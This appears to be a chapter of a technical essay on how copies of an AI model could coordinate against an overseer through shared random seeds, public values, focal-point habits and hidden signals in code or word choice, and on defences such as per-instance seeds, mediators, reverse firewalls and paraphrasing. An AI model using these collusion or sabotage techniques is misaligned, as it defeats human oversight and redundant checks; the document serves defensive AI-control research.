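In *Dicey Games*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) work out the value of shared randomness in a version of matching pennies. A team of three players and an opponent, the Devil, say "heads" or "tails" at the same time. The team wins if all four say the same thing. The team can agree on a plan beforehand, and the Devil knows the plan but can't see their dice.

If each player has a separate die, the best plan is for each to say heads half the time. All three players then match the Devil with probability 1/8, whatever the Devil says. Favouring heads would give the Devil a reason to say tails. If all three can see one common die, they always agree and match the Devil half the time.

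Now suppose each pair of players shares a die that the third can't see. If two players use their common die and the third plays alone, the team wins 1/4 of the time. The best plan wins about 0.278 of the time. Each die shows a number between 0 and 1, and a player says heads if both dice they can see show at least 0.347, and tails otherwise. All three say heads if all three dice show at least 0.347, which has probability 0.653³, or about 0.278. All three say tails if at least two dice show less than 0.347, because every player then sees at least one of those dice. This has probability 3 × 0.347² − 2 × 0.347³, also about 0.278, so the Devil can't gain by preferring one side.

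| Team players | Separate dice | One die for each pair | One common die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.278 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.139 | 0.5 |

With four players, the best plan uses only two of the six dice. The players split into two pairs, and each pair acts as one player. Brice and colleagues conjecture that larger teams should also split into pairs, with one group of three if the number is odd, and they have checked this for up to seven players. Splitting a common source of randomness therefore hurts larger teams more, but they still do better than they would with separate dice.

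### A die the opponent can see

The Devil has no dice in this game because a die he could see would be useless to the team. The team's chance of winning is an average over the die's possible values, and at least one value is as good for the team as that average. The team could therefore always play as if the die had shown that value and do no worse. If all three players followed a common die that the Devil could see, he would say the opposite and win every time, so they would have to go back to their separate dice.

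This argument that a public seed is harmless assumes an opponent who knows the team's plan and acts after seeing the die. An overseer may see the seed without knowing the plan. Suppose an attack works only if five instances in different places act in the same hour of the day. If each picks an hour at random, all five agree on average once in 331,776 days. If a public value appears at midnight and they share a rule for turning it into an hour, they agree every day, though each instance on its own still acts equally often in every hour. An overseer who can read the public value but doesn't know the rule can't tell which hour to watch.

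If the rule combines the public value with a secret key, nobody without the key can predict the result. But the date would work almost as well as a beacon value, because instances that share a key and know the date can already compute a new common number every day. A public seed therefore adds little to their ability to collude, which depends most on having a common plan that the overseer doesn't know.

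Commenters on *Buridan's ass in coordination games* reached a similar conclusion. The post is about two players who have to choose the same option although each sees a slightly different estimate of what the options are worth. It proves that a shared random number lets them do well whatever the true values are, which they can't do with separate random numbers. One commenter replied that randomness doesn't matter, and that anything the players share helps if an adversary has no access to it. Another asked why they couldn't agree on 0.5 in advance. The author answered that someone who knew this could set the values so that the players would often choose different options. So a fixed number can work well, but only against an opponent who doesn't know it.

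A seed known in advance is most dangerous when it also determines which tasks the overseer checks, because the instances can then choose to sabotage only tasks that won't be checked. As with checks on a provider, the random draw that selects tasks to check has to happen after the outputs are logged.

An overseer with access to the model can get closer to the Devil's position by rerunning an instance with many different public values and everything else unchanged. If the value has nothing to do with the task, the choice of program shouldn't depend on it. These reruns would expose a rule that uses every value, but a rule that triggers on one value in a million has only a 0.1% chance of showing up in 1,000 random reruns. The earlier remedy of keeping the value out of the instances' contexts is more reliable.

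### Matching by accident

Even if no instance can see the seed, the sampling software may use the same one for all of them. Two honest instances with the same model, prompt, settings and seed will write the same answer, unless rounding errors make them diverge. If their prompts differ slightly, their choices still tend to match. Colluding instances could exploit this when the choice comes down to a single draw. Each can give all eight versions equal probability, and the shared seed will make them pick the same one.

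Computer scientists study this effect as correlated sampling, in which two parties draw from different distributions without communicating but use the same random numbers. *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) describes the simplest case, with two outcomes. Suppose one reviewer approves a program with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. If each approves whenever a shared random number is below their own probability, they disagree only when the number falls between 0.8 and 0.9. They therefore agree 90% of the time, compared with 74% if they used separate random numbers.

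With more outcomes, the result depends on the sampling method. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) analyses Gumbel-max sampling, which gives each token its own random number. When two draws share these numbers, a token with a very high number tends to be chosen in both. If the two distributions are a total variation distance d apart, the draws match with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), which is about 82% for d = 0.1.

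They also give an exact formula. If the two samplers give token i probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, both pick token j with probability

1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ).

In the earlier variable-name example, one instance gave "total", "sum" and "result" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose a second instance gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so that d is 0.1. With a shared seed, they both pick the same name 88% of the time: "total" 40%, "sum" 30% and "result" 18%. With separate seeds, they would match 36% of the time. Even if the two samplers could communicate, they couldn't match more than 1 − d, or 90%, of the time without changing their distributions.

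Inverse transform sampling has no such guarantee. Suppose one instance picks a whole number uniformly from 1 to 10 and another from 2 to 11, so that d is again 0.1. If both use the same random number, the second always picks one more than the first, so they never match. Gumbel-max sampling would make them match 9 times in 11, which is the guaranteed 82%. The picks under inverse transform sampling are still dependent, though, because anyone who knows one can work out the other.

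Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues proved in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (2016) that no method can guarantee a match with probability greater than (1 − d)/(1 + d) for all distributions. Daliri and colleagues give a shorter proof for some values of d. For d = 1/2, their proof uses three items and three samplers. Each sampler excludes a different item and chooses equally between the other two. All three samplers can therefore never agree, so at most one of the three pairs can match in any draw. Some pair must then match no more than a third of the time, which equals (1 − 1/2)/(1 + 1/2).

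Engineers sometimes want this effect. In speculative decoding, shared random numbers make the small model's guesses match the large model's tokens more often. In tests with Gemma models of 2 and 27 billion parameters, Daliri and colleagues found that Gumbel-max sampling often came close to the highest possible rate of agreement. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) extends the method to cases where one side makes several guesses. Shared random numbers also help researchers compare models, because less of the difference between the models' outputs is due to chance. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that sharing them reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75% on standard tests and changed the models' win rates in head-to-head comparisons.

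The same correlation undermines redundant checks. Suppose several copies of a reviewer each miss a certain flaw 10% of the time, and a single random draw decides each verdict.

| Reviewers | Majority misses it, separate seeds | All miss it, separate seeds | Majority or all miss it, same prompt and seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.001% | 10% |
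| 9 | 0.09% | one in a billion | 10% |

Nine reviewers with the same seed are no better than one, because the software in effect makes only one draw. Their unanimous approval would look like stronger evidence than it is. Rewording their prompts doesn't fix this. If three reviewers have slightly different chances of missing the flaw, say 10%, 12% and 14%, the majority misses it 12% of the time with a shared seed, compared with 3.9% with separate seeds.

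### A separate seed for each instance

The remedy is to seed each instance with a hash of a master value, the request, and the instance's identity. If the hash behaves like a random function, the seeds are unrelated. The reviewers' random errors then become independent, and two fair picks from eight versions match one time in eight. A verifier who knows the master value can still recompute every seed, and a single commitment to that value can cover thousands of instances.

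The five-step protocol described earlier already does this if each instance's call counts as a separate request, because the seed includes the request's serial number. Without separate seeds, Rinberg and colleagues' rule of deriving each random number from all the text so far is not enough. Instances with different prompts get different random numbers, but copies with identical prompts get identical ones, and reviewers who vote on the same program may well have identical prompts.

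If the software joins the numbers without marking where each one ends before hashing them, instance 1 at step 11 and instance 11 at step 1 both become "111" and get the same seed, so each field needs a fixed length or a clear separator. Someone other than the provider should assign the identities before anyone knows the master value. A provider that knew the master value and could choose an instance's name could try several names and keep the one whose seed it preferred. The master value must also stay out of the instances' contexts, because any instance could use it to compute the others' seeds.

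### Coordinating without a seed

Separate seeds affect only the choices that instances make at random, so copies of one model can still coordinate through the weights and tendencies they share. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time Jang and colleagues asked it for a number from 1 to 100, so two copies could name the same number without a shared seed or messages. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of requests, so two copies would match at least 61% of the time, compared with 1% for fair draws.

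The economist Thomas Schelling described how people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out to all of them, now called a focal point. Copies of a model are likely to agree on what stands out. If both instances in the two-part program favour version 3, the security hole appears every time, whatever their seeds. This is like a team in the matching game always playing as if the die had shown the same value. The Devil knows the team's plan, so he would always win, but an overseer who doesn't know the instances' habit may not notice it.

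*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tests whether isolated copies can also pass a message. One copy sees two words, is told which is the target, and describes each. A second copy, with no access to the first one's context, reads the descriptions and tries to name the target. Each of the 300 word pairs appears twice with the target swapped, and the copies score only if they succeed both times, so guessing would score 25%. All seven models ran at temperature 0, so a shared seed can't explain the results.

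Most models did very well when they could use any signal, often by openly stating the answer. When the first copy had to avoid signals that an uninformed reader would notice, most did much worse, but one still succeeded on nearly every word pair. In a smaller test with 30 word pairs, models understood copies of themselves better than they understood other models, although most pairings of different models still did better than chance. That test overstates the advantage of copies because it used only word pairs on which every model had already succeeded with its own copy.

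The experiment shows that at least one model can do this on request, but not that models do it in ordinary work, because both copies knew the rules and the second was looking for a signal. The filter for obvious signals was also a fairly weak model, and Shirnin and Kudelya acknowledge that the line between an open and a hidden signal is partly a matter of opinion. Even so, separate seeds wouldn't help against this kind of message, because it relies on the copies' common habits.

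Drawing from a list, as in the previous section, can stop habits from determining a choice. If both lists contain all eight versions and each draw has its own seed, it doesn't matter that both copies prefer version 3. But habits can still shape the lists. If both copies list only the same four versions, the chance of a match doubles from one in eight to one in four. Using different models for the two halves would reduce shared habits, though the results for mixed pairs suggest it wouldn't remove them.

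### Protocols with only one valid message

Cryptographers usually assume that dishonest participants can talk to one another freely, and design protocols that stay secure anyway. In poker, however, two players cheat just by secretly telling each other their cards. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) asked in *Collusion-Free Protocols* whether a protocol could at least avoid giving such players a way to communicate.

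A protocol without a dealer is collusion-free if cheating players can coordinate no better through it than they could in an ideal game, where each player sits in a sealed room and can talk only to a trusted dealer. They can still agree on a strategy beforehand and signal through their moves in the game, such as the size of a bet.

The difficulty is that secure protocols need randomness, and any random message can hide another, as in Simmons's subliminal channel. Lepinski and colleagues solve this by doing all the random work before the cards are dealt:

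1. The players generate their keys and other random values. They can hide messages at this stage, but nobody has any cards to talk about yet.
2. As the last step of this stage, each player gives every other player an unpredictable value in a sealed envelope. All the envelopes must be on the table before anyone opens one, so nobody can use an envelope to pass on what was in another.
3. The game begins, and from then on players communicate only by public announcement. For each move a player chooses, there is exactly one valid message. If a player sends anything else, the honest players notice and stop the game.

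Each message comes with a proof that the player followed the rules. The proof reveals nothing else and has only one acceptable form, so the player can't hide a signal in the choice of proof. Without the envelopes, a cheat could tell an accomplice its secret key before the game, and the accomplice could use the key to read private information from the proofs. A value from even one honest player makes the key unpredictable.

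The method works for any finite game in which every move is public. Lepinski and colleagues proved that it needs envelopes to cover all such games, and that it can't be extended to all games of unlimited length or all games with private moves. Poker qualifies if everyone sees which cards a player exchanges, but not if they see only how many. The method doesn't stop players from signaling outside the protocol, such as by coughing or by timing their messages.

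### A mediator between the players

In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues replace the envelopes with a mediator through whom all messages pass. They compare this setup to an auction held by an Israeli health fund, which put the bidders in separate rooms without phones while an auctioneer went from room to room. A server could act as the mediator.

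For each message, the sender and the mediator run a joint computation that gives the mediator the message. The mediator then sends every other participant a fresh commitment to the message. The commitments hide the message, and the mediator chooses their randomness, so an accomplice learns nothing from them. At the end, each participant gets its result through another joint computation with the mediator. This works for any calculation the participants want to do together, but it prevents collusion only if the mediator is honest. If the mediator is dishonest, cheats can communicate through it, but honest participants keep the usual guarantees of privacy and correctness.

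A participant can also signal by quitting. If a protocol has 1,000 rounds and everyone sees when a participant drops out, the choice of round can carry about 10 bits. In Alwen and colleagues' version, the mediator sends a dummy message in the missing participant's place. The others learn only at the end that someone dropped out, not who it was or when, so quitting conveys at most one bit.

*Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator* (Ciampi, Lu and Zikas, 2020) argues that all earlier protocols of this kind rest on assumptions too strong to meet in practice, such as physical envelopes and ballot boxes, or isolation so extreme that participants can reach only the mediator. That criticism is convincing for people and companies, but isolation is easier to arrange for AI instances. An operator can run each instance in a closed environment, send all its messages through one program and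 deliver them at fixed times so that timing carries no signal.

### Firewalls that re-randomize messages

A reverse firewall sits between a machine and the network and changes the randomness in outgoing messages without changing what they mean. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015) introduced the idea after Edward Snowden's disclosures, to stop a tampered machine from leaking secrets through a protocol it appears to follow correctly. The firewall isn't a trusted third party, and nobody has to give it their secret keys.

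ElGamal encryption shows how this can work. Take the prime 23, the base 5 and the secret key 3, which gives a public key of 5³ = 10 modulo 23. To encrypt the number 4, a machine picks a random r and sends 5^r and 4 · 10^r, both modulo 23. With r = 2, it sends 2 and 9. A tampered machine could choose r to encode a secret. The firewall picks its own random number, say 4, and multiplies the two values by 5⁴ and 10⁴, which are 4 and 18 modulo 23. It sends on 8 and 1, which is what the machine would have sent if r had been 6, so an accomplice can no longer tell which r the machine chose. The receiver still recovers the 4 by cubing 8 to get 6 and dividing 1 by 6 modulo 23.

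The firewall can do this because the encryption has a mathematical structure that lets anyone refresh the randomness without the key. Chakraborty, Ganesh and Sarkar (2022) point out that all known reverse firewalls depend on such structure. Reverse firewalls are also usually designed on the assumption that the tampered machine still does its job correctly, as Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen explain in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*. An untrusted model whose answers all pass review is similar to such a machine, but there is no formula for changing everything in ordinary text except its meaning.

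### What could carry over to free text

The principle of one valid message applies well to the provider, because the fixed-seed check already allows it only one token at each position, apart from rounding. It doesn't apply to the model's own choices, because a collusion-free protocol leaves players free to choose their moves and removes only the extra choices in how they announce them. When a model writes a program, the program is its move, so if eight versions are acceptable, even a perfectly collusion-free protocol would let the model send 3 bits by choosing among them.

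Designers can limit this by restricting what instances may send one another. A reviewer that can answer only "approve" or "reject" sends at most one bit per program, whereas a page of comments could hold hundreds. If the reviewer also has to list faulty lines, software can sort the line numbers so that their order carries no information. Software that passes messages between instances can also treat failures as the mediator does, sending a standard message when an instance times out so that the others can't infer anything from it.

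The mediator's main protection doesn't carry over to instances that work together, because they normally have to read one another's output. A reviewer, for example, can't check code if it receives only a commitment to it. The mediator therefore has to forward readable text, which makes it more like a reverse firewall for text.

A partial version is practical for code. A formatter can remove comments, standardise spacing and replace variable names with numbered ones. In the earlier example of a program with 43 bits of free choice, standard names alone would remove 41 of them, leaving the type of loop and the position of the helper function. But if the "while" loop makes a break-in easier, that weakness remains. To remove it, the formatter would have to rewrite the loop as well, and it can do that only if its designer has decided that the two kinds of loop are interchangeable.

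For ordinary prose, the closest equivalent is a trusted model that paraphrases every message before another instance reads it. This can destroy signals in the wording, but Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues warn in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) that it leaves signals in the meaning intact and often makes the agents worse at their tasks. If an instance signals by recommending one of eight equally good database products, a faithful paraphrase has to keep the recommendation. To remove that signal, something other than the instance has to choose the product.
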